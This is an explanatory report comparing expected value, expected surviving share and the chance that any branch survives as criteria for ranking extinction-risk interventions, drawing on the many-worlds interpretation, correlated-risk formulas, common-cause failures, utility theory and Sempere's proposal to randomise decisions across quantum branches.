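# Expected value or the chance that some branch survives: how the measure of risk changes verdicts on catastrophe interventions

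## What is being counted, and what are the three ways of adding it up?

Human extinction could come from a natural event, such as a large asteroid impact, or from human action, such as an engineered pandemic. People usually compare interventions to lower the risk by expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Other measures are possible when many outcomes may all be real together. On one reading of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps dividing into separate histories. Humanity may one day settle several planets, and other civilisations may exist far away. For any such collection, we can ask how much of it survives on average, how likely it is that some part survives, or how likely it is that a large part does. An intervention can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

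Two possible histories, or branches, that each make up half of the whole are enough to show how the measures differ. Suppose first that the branches share a 50% risk, so that people either survive in both or die in both. Now suppose instead that people are certain to survive in exactly one branch. In both cases, half of the whole survives on average, and a person who cannot tell which branch will be hers faces a 50% risk of death. But the chance that anyone survives in at least one branch is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

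### Many worlds, decoherence and weight

In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives at once. Each alternative has a number called its amplitude. According to the textbook account, a measurement makes one alternative actual and removes the others, and the probability of each result equals the squared size of its amplitude (the Born rule). In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that measurement doesn't remove any of the alternatives. On his view, as Blackshaw and Franklin explain in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), a measurement is an ordinary physical interaction, the quantum state never collapses, and every result occurs, each with its own copy of the observer. This is the many-worlds interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*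 (2002), the other worlds exist in the same space and time as our own.

Decoherence keeps the branches apart. Superposed alternatives can interfere with one another, roughly as two sets of ripples on a pond do, and this interference is the experimental evidence that both alternatives are present. When an object interacts with air, light and the rest of its surroundings, the interference quickly drops to almost nothing, and each alternative then evolves as if the others were absent. Blackshaw and Franklin use a version of Schrödinger's cat, in which a quantum event decides whether a vial of poison kills the animal. After decoherence, there is a history with a live cat and a history with a dead one, and neither has any noticeable effect on the other. Branches are these effectively separate histories, which are large-scale patterns in the quantum state with no sharp boundaries.

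The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, and the weights of all branches sum to one. When a branch splits, the weights of its successors sum to its own weight. Wallace (2005) makes this a defining condition of branching with weights in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. For example, if someone tosses a fair quantum coin and tosses a second one only if the first lands heads, the heads branch splits into two branches of weight one quarter each, while the tails branch keeps its weight of one half.

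Branches have to be measured by weight rather than counted, because there is no definite number of them. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) gives the example of a description that yields 100 branches and a finer description of the same reality that yields 10,000. There is no fact about which is correct, and no reason to expect even the ratios between branch counts to stay the same. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007) makes the same point. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) dissents and defends a way of counting based on equal amplitudes. Its ratios agree with the quantum weights, so using it would not change a calculation of how much survives. The "two branches" of the opening case are therefore shorthand for two groups of branches, each with a total weight of one half. Whether anyone ought to value branches in proportion to weight is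 a separate question from whether weight is well defined.

Physicists and philosophers dispute the whole many-worlds picture. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal Nature that drew more than 1,100 responses. About 36% of respondents favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach, and 15% favoured many worlds. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct rather than merely adequate or useful. Nature had emailed more than 15,000 researchers, so the respondents were a small, self-selected minority of the field. Blackshaw and Franklin report strong disagreement among philosophers over what probability can mean when every result occurs, and over whether patterns in a quantum state amount to worlds at all. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) attacks the attempt to recover quantum probabilities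 from rules of rational choice, arguing that among so many branches there will always be people who break any such rule and prosper.

### Ignorance that every branch shares

The two arrangements in the opening case differ because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. A digit of pi so far along that nobody has calculated it is the same in every branch, since arithmetic does not depend on how atoms decay. A person who guesses the digit is therefore right everywhere or wrong everywhere. A quantum coin, a device whose result depends on a quantum event, lands heads in some branches and tails in others. Miller and Turchin compare the two in *quantum immortality*, using a thought experiment about a sleeper who guesses a digit of pi before a series of coin flips.

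Shared uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that is the same in every branch, so either all branches survive or none do. The fact need not be mathematical. For instance, whether a certain kind of pathogen could kill everyone may depend on biology that is the same in every future branch.

*quantum versus logical bombs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the contrast with a choice about whether to pay five euros. A madwoman has wired a doomsday machine to a supercomputer that will work out the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Everyone lives if the digit is zero and dies otherwise. For five euros, a bystander can replace this trigger with a quantum one that spares a tenth of the branch weight and destroys the rest. If all ten digits are equally likely, the original trigger gives a 10% chance that everything survives, while the quantum trigger guarantees that a tenth does. The average surviving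 share is a tenth in both cases, but the swap raises the chance of any survivors from 10% to 100%. The post includes a guess that most people would pay, but no poll to support it.

That 100% holds only if the many-worlds interpretation is true. A commenter on the post points out that if there is just one world, the quantum trigger is an ordinary random trigger. Uncertainty about the interpretation is shared across all branches, because it can't be true in some and false in others. Someone who gives it probability p should put the chance of any survivor after the swap at p + (1 − p)/10, which is 55% when p is one half. The average surviving amount stays at a tenth for any p.

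Real uncertainty is usually a mix of the kind we have about a digit of pi, which is the same in every branch, and the kind we have about a quantum coin, which lands differently in different branches. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2022) proposed using quantum randomness to make large decisions so that branches would be less likely to share one fate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, objected to the assumption that quantum randomness arises only in special devices. In some tosses of an ordinary coin, the throw practically determines the result. In a long enough toss, the result depends on collisions with air molecules, whose movements are largely quantum-random. Stating that the risk of extinction is 50% therefore does not specify how much of that risk is shared across branches.

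So a possible future also differs from a future branch. A possible future is a way things may turn out as far as someone knows, whereas every future branch will exist if the interpretation is right. While the digit of pi is unknown, there are ten possible futures, one for each value it might have, but nine of them correspond to no branch. For the same reason, a 1% chance that humanity survives some danger does not imply that people survive in 1% of the branches. They may survive in nearly all of them or in none, with the 1% expressing ignorance about which.

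Wallace keeps possibility and branching apart by using "futures" for future states of the entire universe, each of which may contain many branches. This usage suits the report because it lets us spread probabilities over possible futures and weights over the branches within each one. *Eternalism and Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes Wilson's quantum modal realism, which instead ties possible worlds to the branches themselves. But someone who accepts that view can still be ignorant of a digit of pi, and her ignorance concerns every branch at once.

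### The surviving share and the three criteria

Number the branches from 1 to n and let wᵢ be the weight of branch i. Let Sᵢ equal 1 if people survive in branch i and 0 if they do not. The surviving share is then

F = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

and lies between 0 and 1. Where uncertainty is shared, F is itself uncertain. In the opening case the shared risk makes F either 0 or 1, with equal probability, whereas the split fixes F at one half. If there were no shared uncertainty of any kind, F would be a single known number, and it would make little sense to speak of the chance that it exceeds zero.

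*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* contains a model that falls between the two arrangements. It uses two enormous numbers, A and B, which could be long runs of the digits of pi and of e. A quantum coin decides which number matters. In the heads branch humanity dies if A is a product of exactly two primes, and in the tails branch it dies if B is. The coin's result differs between branches, but the facts about A and B are the same in both. If each number has a 1/2 probability of being such a product, and neither fact is evidence about the other, then F is 0 with probability 1/4, 1/2 with probability 1/2, and 1 with probability 1/4.

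A criterion is a rule for ranking interventions by their spread of outcomes. The three criteria, with a variant of one of them, are these:

- **Expected value.** Let vᵢ be the value of what happens in branch i. The value of a whole future is V = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, and the criterion is the average of V over all possible futures, E[V].
- **Chance of any survivor.** This is P(F > 0), the probability that people survive in at least one branch. A variant sets a threshold t above zero and takes P(F ≥ t). One of the commenters on the forum post, for example, takes the chance that at least 40% of future worlds survive.
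- **Surviving share.** This is F itself. Because F may be uncertain, a ranking by surviving share normally uses its average, E[F].

The average share has a simple form. If pᵢ is the probability that people survive in branch i, then E[F] = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. Nothing in that sum depends on whether the branches live and die together. P(F > 0) depends on it heavily, and so does the threshold version, as the cases so far illustrate:

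| Arrangement | Possible values of F | E[F] | P(F > 0) | P(F ≥ 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches, shared risk | 0 or 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two branches, the numbers A and B | 0, ½ or 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Two branches, exactly one survives | ½ | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Bomb with the pi trigger | 0 or 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bomb with the quantum trigger, many worlds true | 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 0% |

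With a single world, the sum has only one term, so F is either 0 or 1, and E[F], P(F > 0) and P(F ≥ t) all equal the ordinary probability of survival. Moving from one world to many does not by itself change the expected value. Vinding argues in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* that a small probability of a very bad outcome in one world is, in expectation, as important to avoid as the same outcome in an equivalent share of branches.

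Expected value, E[V], and expected surviving share, E[F], rank interventions the same way if extinction has no value and every surviving unit of weight is worth the same amount v, because then E[V] = v × E[F]. The second condition fails when survival is worth more in some branches than in others. Suppose exactly one of two branches of equal weight survives, and survival is worth 100 in the first and 10 in the second. F is one half in either case, but V is 50 if the first survives and 5 if the second does.

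It can also fail because the first surviving unit matters more than later ones. One commenter on the forum post said that no amount of splitting the world could raise the expected value of the future. Another replied that it could if value depends on how events are spread across branches, much as a perfect duplicate of the Mona Lisa might be worth less than the original. Both are right on their own assumptions. The formula for V above adds up the branches, so it excludes any such dependence. In the extreme case, a person cares only that somebody, somewhere, survives. She values a future at 1 if F exceeds zero and at 0 otherwise, and the average of that value equals the chance that anyone survives.

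### Settlements, civilisations and people

These definitions also work outside quantum mechanics. For ten settlements on ten planets, wᵢ can be one tenth or the settlement's share of the total population. A commenter on *quantum versus logical bombs* recast the bomb in terms of planets, comparing a nine-in-ten chance that an unknown digit leads to all of humanity being wiped out with the certain destruction of nine planets out of ten. For distant civilisations, each Sᵢ indicates whether one civilisation survives. For individual people, F is the fraction of the population left alive, and the chance of any survivor is the chance that humanity avoids extinction.

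The formula leaves out some differences between the collections. Settlements have a definite number and can communicate with each other, and another commenter expected this communication to have massive long-term effects. Branches have no definite number and cannot communicate. The meaning of "extinction" also depends on the collection. Humanity is not extinct if nine planets out of ten are lost, but if people die out across nine tenths of the branch weight, humanity is extinct in each of those branches, and survivors in other branches can do nothing about it.

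Sᵢ counts a branch as surviving if people are alive in it. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become, such as a collapse with no recovery or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. If people survive such an event, their branch still adds as much to F as a flourishing branch of equal weight. Sempere's proposal concerns extinction, and in the forum version he concedes that he had given little thought to other existential risks, although some of the replies discuss existential catastrophe instead. One can adapt the formula to existential catastrophe by setting Sᵢ to 1 only for branches that escape every such catastrophe. The resulting share can never be larger than the share in which people merely survive, and it may be much smaller.

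## How can one intervention rank first on one criterion and last on another?

An intervention can change the prospects of a collection of branches or settlements by lowering the risk each one faces, or by decorrelation, which makes their fates less dependent on one another without changing the individual risks. The expected share that survives depends only on the individual risks, while the chance that at least one survives also depends on how correlated they are. The two criteria can therefore rank two interventions differently when one mostly lowers the risks and the other mostly decorrelates them.

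### Two outcomes with correlated risks

Suppose two outcomes of equal weight, such as two groups of branches or two settlements, each have probability q of extinction. The correlation r between their fates is 1 if they always share a fate, 0 if the fate of one is no evidence about the fate of the other, and negative if extinction in one makes survival in the other more likely.

If the two fates are independent, both outcomes end in extinction with probability q². For two events that each have probability q, the correlation is the amount by which the probability of both happening exceeds q², divided by q(1 − q). Rearranging gives

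P(extinction in both) = q² + r·q(1 − q)

and the chance of any survivor is what remains:

P(F > 0) = 1 − q² − r·q(1 − q)

The expected share is 1 − q for any r. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) uses the same joint probability for two people who may both die, with risks that can differ between them.

When q is one half, the formula gives a 50% chance of any survivor at r = 1, 75% at r = 0 and 100% at r = −1. These are the three two-branch arrangements from before: the shared risk, the numbers A and B, and the case where exactly one branch survives. The same formula is enough to produce a reversal. Suppose the starting point is a fully shared risk of 50%, and compare three interventions:

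| Intervention | q | r | Expected share | Chance of any survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower the shared risk | 45% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Make the risks independent | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Make the risks independent, but add risk to each | 55% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The intervention in the last row makes every branch more dangerous. If the only alternatives are doing nothing and lowering the shared risk, it ranks last by the expected share of branches that survive and first by the chance that at least one branch survives.

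Decorrelation also makes it less likely that both outcomes survive, which neither column shows. The probability that both survive is (1 − q)² + r·q(1 − q), so lowering r reduces it by exactly as much as it raises the chance that at least one survives. With q at one half, moving from a shared risk to independent risks raises the chance of at least one survivor from 50% to 75% and cuts the chance that both survive from 50% to 25%. Exactly one survivor becomes more likely, while both surviving and neither surviving become less likely.

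The effect of decorrelation depends on q. Reducing r from 1 to 0 raises the chance that at least one branch survives by q(1 − q), which is 25 percentage points when q is one half but only about one point when q is 1% or 99%. The chance rises from 99% to 99.99% when q is 1%, and from 1% to 1.99% when q is 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can therefore nearly double the chance that at least one branch survives without making any branch safer.

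Negative correlation can raise the chance that some branch survives above what independence gives, but only within limits. As Bernard and colleagues point out, the full range of correlations from −1 to 1 is available only when both risks equal one half. If each branch has a 10% risk of extinction, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.11, and at that value the two branches never both go extinct. If each risk is 90%, the lowest correlation is also about −0.11, but the chance that at least one branch survives is then only 20%, compared with 19% under independence.

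### Limits that hold for any number of outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the chance of any survivor can vary a great deal even when every survival probability is known. Let pᵢ be the probability that people survive in outcome i. Then

largest pᵢ ≤ P(F > 0) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The lower limit holds because there are survivors somewhere whenever the safest outcome survives. The upper limit holds because adding up the survival probabilities counts a future more than once if several outcomes survive in it, so the sum is never too low. Probability theorists call these limits the Fréchet inequalities. The chance of survivors somewhere equals the lower limit if riskier outcomes survive only when safer ones do, and the upper limit if the outcomes survive together as rarely as possible.

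Bernard and colleagues give an example that reaches both limits. One person faces a 1/2 risk of death and another a 1/4 risk, so the expected number of deaths is 3/4 however the risks are related. If the risks are independent, both people die with probability 1/8. If the risks overlap as much as possible, both die with probability 1/4, and if they overlap as little as possible, they never both die. The chance that at least one person survives is therefore 7/8, 3/4 or 1, respectively. The inequalities give the same range, since the individual survival probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4.

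At the lower limit, where the risks overlap fully, the chance that anyone survives depends only on the safest person's risk. Suppose two people face risks of 1/2 and 1/4, and someone reduces the greater risk to 1/4. This makes their risks equal, an aim that the literature on public risk calls equity, and raises the expected share of survivors from 0.625 to 0.75. The chance that at least one person survives stays at 0.75, because the safer person already survived in every case in which the other now does.

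If ten outcomes each have a 1% chance of survival, the chance that at least one survives is 1% if they all survive or fail together, 9.6% if they are independent, and at most 10% under any arrangement. So when survival is unlikely in each outcome, most of the possible gain comes from making the outcomes independent, and very little comes from arranging for some to survive when others fail.

With three or more branches, the correlations between pairs don't determine the chance that at least one branch survives. Suppose three branches each face a 50% risk of extinction and every pair has a correlation of zero. If all three risks are independent, all three branches go extinct with probability 1/8, so the chance of any survivor is 87.5%. If the third branch instead goes extinct exactly when the first two both survive or both go extinct, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but all three go extinct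 with probability 1/4 and the chance of any survivor falls to 75%. If the third goes extinct exactly when only one of the first two does, the pairs are again uncorrelated, but at least one branch always survives. Bernard and colleagues treat larger groups separately for the same reason, because pairwise correlations carry too little information about how several risks combine.

### Ten outcomes and a common cause

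A common cause is a single event or fact that destroys all the outcomes at once. Its effect is easiest to see in a model with two stages. With probability c, the common cause happens and nobody survives anywhere. Otherwise each of n equally weighted outcomes faces its own separate risk s, and these separate risks are independent. Then

E[F] = (1 − c)(1 − s)

P(F > 0) = (1 − c)(1 − sⁿ)

Suppose ten outcomes share a common cause of failure, which has a 5% chance of striking them all together, and each also faces a separate 50% risk. One intervention cuts every separate risk to 10%. Another cuts the common cause to 4%. A third replaces the common cause with a 5% risk that strikes each outcome independently, which leaves each outcome's total risk unchanged.

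| Intervention | Expected share | Chance of any survivor | Chance that at least five survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.949 | 0.592 |
| Cut separate risks to 10% | 0.855 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Cut the common cause to 4% | 0.480 | 0.959 | 0.598 |
| Turn the common cause into separate 5% risks | 0.475 | 0.998 | 0.560 |

Cutting the separate risks adds 0.38 to the expected share, while cutting the common cause adds 0.005. Even eliminating the common cause would raise the expected share only to 0.5. But cutting the common cause adds about 0.01 to the chance that at least one outcome survives, roughly eleven times as much as cutting the separate risks does. Turning the common cause into separate risks ranks first on this criterion, although it does not raise the expected share and lowers the chance that at least half of the outcomes survive.

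When ten outcomes each face a separate 50% risk, the chance that all ten fail is only about one in a thousand, so reducing those risks can barely raise the chance that at least one survives. The common cause limits that chance to 1 − c, or 95% here, however much the separate risks are reduced.

This protection is weaker with fewer outcomes, and below seven the reversal disappears. With one outcome, cutting the separate risk is far better on either criterion. With six, cutting the separate risk still gives the higher chance of at least one survivor, 0.950 against 0.945. With seven, cutting the common cause gives the higher chance, 0.953 against 0.950.

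The reversal also depends on how many of the ten outcomes must survive. If at least three must survive, rather than at least one, cutting the separate risks gives a 0.950 chance of success and cutting the common cause gives 0.908. In this example, someone who wants to avoid extinction everywhere, but who would also be unhappy with only one or two survivors, should therefore prefer to cut the separate risks, the option with the higher expected share.

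A common cause can account for most of the risk of losing everything even when the correlation between outcomes is small. In the starting case, the overall risk to each outcome is 52.5%, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.05, so each pair looks almost independent. Yet all ten go extinct with probability 5.1%, nearly all of it due to the common cause. If the ten risks were fully independent at 52.5% each, the probability would be only 0.16%.

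Engineers meet the same problem when they install backup equipment. Suppose a system has ten components, each of which fails with probability 1%, and it works as long as at least one of them does. If failures are independent, the whole system fails with probability 10⁻²⁰. If one in a hundred of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all ten, the probability is about 10⁻⁴. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) concludes from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat built-in redundancy. An earlier NRC notice gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and the 1985 loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant as examples.

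The nuclear record also suggests that it is hard to know whether risks are separate. Failures can share a cause, such as a common design, a common environment or poor maintenance, that may not be visible in the components. NRC describes plant operators who tried to prove that a failure was isolated by testing the backup equipment or comparing small parts, when the underlying fault was in the organisation. For the same reason, a settlement's survival of one disaster is weak evidence that it would survive every disaster that could destroy other settlements.

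Whether a danger is a common cause depends on the collection and on how its members live. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for decorrelating risks across parts of humanity as an alternative to minimising them. According to the post, this approach is likely to be at least somewhat effective against asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but unlikely to work against AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. These judgements are based on plausible mechanisms, not measured correlations, but they identify the dangers for which the last row of the table might be achievable.

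The post gives examples of cities that are each designed to survive one danger. A city built to survive pandemics would strictly limit the entry of people and goods, and might specialise in work that needs little of either, such as software development. A city built to survive nuclear war could have looser borders, but it would need food that does not depend on sunlight and diplomatic relations good enough to keep it from becoming a target. Each design separates the city from one shared risk but leaves it exposed to others. In the ten-outcome model, suppose a pandemic accounts for 2 percentage points of the 5% common-cause risk, and the rest comes from something no city could escape. Even perfect protection against pandemics could then raise the chance that some branch survives to at most 97%.

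### One policy everywhere or two policies in different branches

The choice of a policy can also create common causes. Suppose a government must choose between policy A, which gives humanity a 60% chance of survival, and policy B, which gives it a 50% chance. Whether each policy works depends on a different fact that is the same in every branch, and the two facts are independent. The government can adopt A in every branch, or it can let a quantum coin decide, so that half of the branch weight gets A and half gets B.

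| Does A work? | Does B work? | Probability | Share surviving under A everywhere | Share surviving under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 1 | ½ |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 0 | ½ |
| No | No | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With A everywhere, the expected share and the chance of any survivor are both 0.60. Splitting raises the chance of any survivor to 0.80, but lowers the expected share to 0.55 and the chance that every branch survives from 0.60 to 0.30. The expected share falls because of the middle two rows. Splitting loses half the weight when only A works (probability 0.30) and saves half when only B works (probability 0.20).

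The benefit depends on the decision differing between branches. If the government chose between A and B according to whether some uncalculated digit of pi is even or odd, the same policy would apply in every branch. The expected share and the chance that any branch survives would both be 0.55, so the government would lose some of the advantage of A for no gain.

It also depends on the two policies not failing for the same reason. With these probabilities, the chance of any survivor after splitting can be anywhere from 0.60 to 1. It is 0.60 if B fails whenever A fails, which might happen if both policies relied on the same mistaken assumption about a pathogen. Splitting then reduces the expected share without raising the chance of any survivor.

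The split can be uneven. If policy A gets a share w of the weight and B gets the rest, the expected share is 0.5 + 0.1w, while the chance of any survivor is 0.80 for every w between 0 and 1. Compared with A alone, a quantum device that assigned 99% of the weight to A and 1% to B would raise the chance of any survivor from 0.60 to 0.80 and lower the expected share only from 0.6 to 0.599. But this gain may matter little, since a fifth of the time the only survivors would be in branches with 1% of the total weight. Anyone who would give up only a little expected share for survival in so small a fraction of the weight needs a criterion between the two.

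### The chance of any survivor as an expected utility

Such criteria exist and, like the ones already in use, they come from expected utility theory, which tells a decision-maker to assign a number, a utility, to every possible result and choose the option with the highest average utility. When utility equals F, this rule ranks interventions by expected share. Someone who cares only that somebody survives has an unusual utility function, a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as F exceeds zero, and for them the same rule ranks interventions by the chance of any survivor.

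Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove a general version of this. They show that the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty, fit maximising expected utility and maximising the probability of meeting a possibly uncertain target equally well. In the second description, the utility of a result is the probability that it meets the target. The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the result.

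Both criteria can be expressed as the probability that the share of future worlds that survive meets a target. If the target is any share above zero, this is the chance that at least one world survives. If the target is 40%, as one commenter on Sempere's post suggested, utility jumps from 0 to 1 at a share of 0.4 instead of just above zero. Now suppose someone is unsure what share would be good enough and thinks the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A share F then meets the target with probability F, so maximising the chance of success is the same as maximising the expected share.

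So a critic can't fairly object that choosing by the chance that some branch survives is inconsistent. The critic has to question the utility function, and in particular whether going from survival in a millionth of the branches to survival in all of them is worth nothing. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory, would raise a different question because it changes how probabilities enter the sum.

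Power functions, which give a surviving share F the value F to the power a, lie between the step and the straight line when a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1, the value is the share itself. For smaller a, the first part of the share to survive matters more than later parts, and the function approaches the step as a approaches 0. In Bordley and LiCalzi's terms, an exponent below 1 expresses a conservative view of the target, in which low targets are more likely than high ones.

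With this family, we can calculate how far someone must move from the expected share before splitting between policies A and B becomes the better choice. Choosing A is worth 0.6 for every a, because either everything survives or nothing does. An even split is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × (½)ᵃ.

| Power a | Value of half surviving | A everywhere | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
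| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 0.60 | Close to 0.80 |

The even split is better when a is below about 0.74, which means that survival in half of the branches is worth more than 60% as much as survival in all of them. The same 60% threshold applies to any utility function that assigns 0 to extinction everywhere and 1 to survival everywhere, whether or not it is a power. A person who values survival in the first half of the branches moderately more than survival in the second half can therefore favour the split, even if they care about more than whether somebody survives.

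The common-cause example requires a much more extreme preference. With ten outcomes, cutting the common cause from 5% to 4% beats cutting the separate risks from 50% to 10% only when a is below about 0.015. At that power, survival in one outcome out of ten is worth about 97% of survival in all ten. Both examples reverse the ranking between the same two criteria, but people with ordinary differences of opinion about how much a partial loss matters would disagree only about the choice between A and a split.

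If a is above 1, the preference reverses. At a = 2, survival in half of the branches is worth a quarter of survival in all of them, and an even split is worth 0.425. Someone with this utility function would prefer branches to share the same fate, and would give something up to increase their correlation.

### Double or nothing

The examples so far gave every surviving outcome the same value, so expected value and the expected share agreed. A repeated bet can make them disagree.

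Suppose a bet on a quantum coin doubles the value of the world in 51% of the branch weight and destroys everything in the other 49%. The surviving branches can take the same bet again. After n rounds, people survive in 0.51ⁿ of the weight, and each surviving branch is worth 2ⁿ times the starting value. The expected value is the product of the two, or 1.02ⁿ times the starting value.

| Rounds | Value in a surviving branch | Surviving share | Expected value | Chance of any survivor |
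|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.24 | 1 |

The three criteria lead to different verdicts on playing another round. Each further round raises the expected value. It also sharply reduces the surviving share, so that after ten rounds people survive in only 0.12% of the branch weight. It doesn't change the chance that someone survives in at least one branch, because some branch still survives after any finite number of rounds.

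The 100% in the last column again holds only if the many-worlds interpretation is true and the coin is the only danger. In a single world, or with a coin whose result is the same in every branch, the chance that anyone survives ten rounds is also 0.12%, and the expected value is still 1.22.

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put a bet with these odds to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent donor to effective altruism. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, 2024). In the podcast transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Cowen first asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt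 strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing it.

Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical on the assumption of "noninteracting universes", since people in the same universe might eventually have colonised the other planet anyway, in which case a second Earth might not double the value. Cowen asked what chance there was that anything would be left, and whether repeated play would lead to nonexistence through the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game whose prize doubles with each successful toss has an infinite expected value even though a player almost always wins little. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an "enormously valuable existence". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution,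 the blog Cowen co-writes, later reprinted the exchange.

Neither man mentioned quantum branches, and the usual answer to Cowen's question about what would be left is almost certainly nothing. With a quantum coin, the valuable existence in Bankman-Fried's reply would be real, but only in a minute share of the branch weight. His caveat would still matter. Different branches cannot interact, but the two Earths in a winning branch could be within reach of each other. If the people of the first Earth would have settled the second planet anyway, winning the bet gives them less than it appears to.

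A small discount of this kind is enough to change the recommendation. The first round raises expected value only if two Earths are worth more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as much as one, so the second Earth must add at least 96% as much value as the first. Someone who judges by expected value alone should still decline the bet if she thinks the second Earth would add only 90% as much. At Cowen's odds, expected value and the surviving share therefore conflict only for people who think value grows almost in proportion to the number of Earths.

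*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a series of bets that is much harder to refuse. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

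Valuing a second Earth at 90% of the first is reason enough to refuse Cowen's bet, but a similar discount on extra years of life would not justify refusing the devil's exchanges. Every exchange would still raise expected value if each prize were worth only 1% more than the one before, instead of ten times as much. Someone who maximises expected value would eventually stop exchanging if extra years added value slowly enough, but the devil could then tempt her with a still longer life for the same 0.1%. She will refuse every such offer only if there is an upper limit on how valuable a prize can be. Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty does not depend on expected value in particular. Any theory must favour tiny chances of vast gains over excellent certainties (which they call reckless), reject enormous gains to avoid a minute increase in risk (which they call timid), or deny that if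 one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Expected value with no upper limit on value is reckless in this sense. The chance that anyone survives is a timid criterion when there is only one world or when all branches share the risk, because no improvement in the survivors' lives, however large, can make up for a slightly higher chance that no one survives. But if a quantum event decided whether each ticket worked, the same criterion would give no reason to refuse any of the exchanges, since some branch would always receive the prize.

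Beckstead and Thomas also describe a drawback of timid theories, which can make the best choice depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can affect. It applies here because, for someone who wants only that some survivors exist somewhere, the value of protecting humanity depends on whether distant civilisations exist and will last.

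## Can randomising a decision across branches protect humanity?

In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (February 2022), Nuño Sempere proposed using quantum measurements to settle large decisions, so as to raise the chance that people survive in at least one branch. He did not claim that this would make any branch safer.

### From paint colours to funding decisions

Suppose someone uses a quantum device to choose the colour of her house. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, there are then branches with each colour. But an asteroid, a pandemic or an AI system that kills everyone in the blue-house branches will almost always do the same in the green-house branches, so the chance that anyone survives barely changes. Sempere then considers randomising a decision that might affect whether humanity survives. The branches then face the danger in different circumstances,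 and extinction in one is weaker evidence of extinction in another. If the risk is 50%, he writes, the chance that at least one branch survives rises from 50% to 75%. He accepts that the total weight of the surviving branches stays the same.

The 75% figure requires the two fates to be fully independent, which is a lot to expect of one decision. For an even split, a short formula shows how much the decision has to matter. A future in which both halves survive has a surviving share of 1, and a future in which only one does has a share of one half, so

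P(F > 0) = E[F] + ½ × P(the two fates differ)

In Sempere's example, the branches' fates differ half the time, which raises the chance that humanity survives in at least one branch from 50% to 75%. If a funding decision changes whether humanity survives in only one of every hundred possible futures, randomising it raises that chance from 50% to 50.5%. Sempere says that partial independence still gives partial protection, and he has many splits in mind. Ten such decisions could raise the chance to 55%, but only if each matters in a different set of futures. If they all matter in the same ones, the chance stays at 50.5%.

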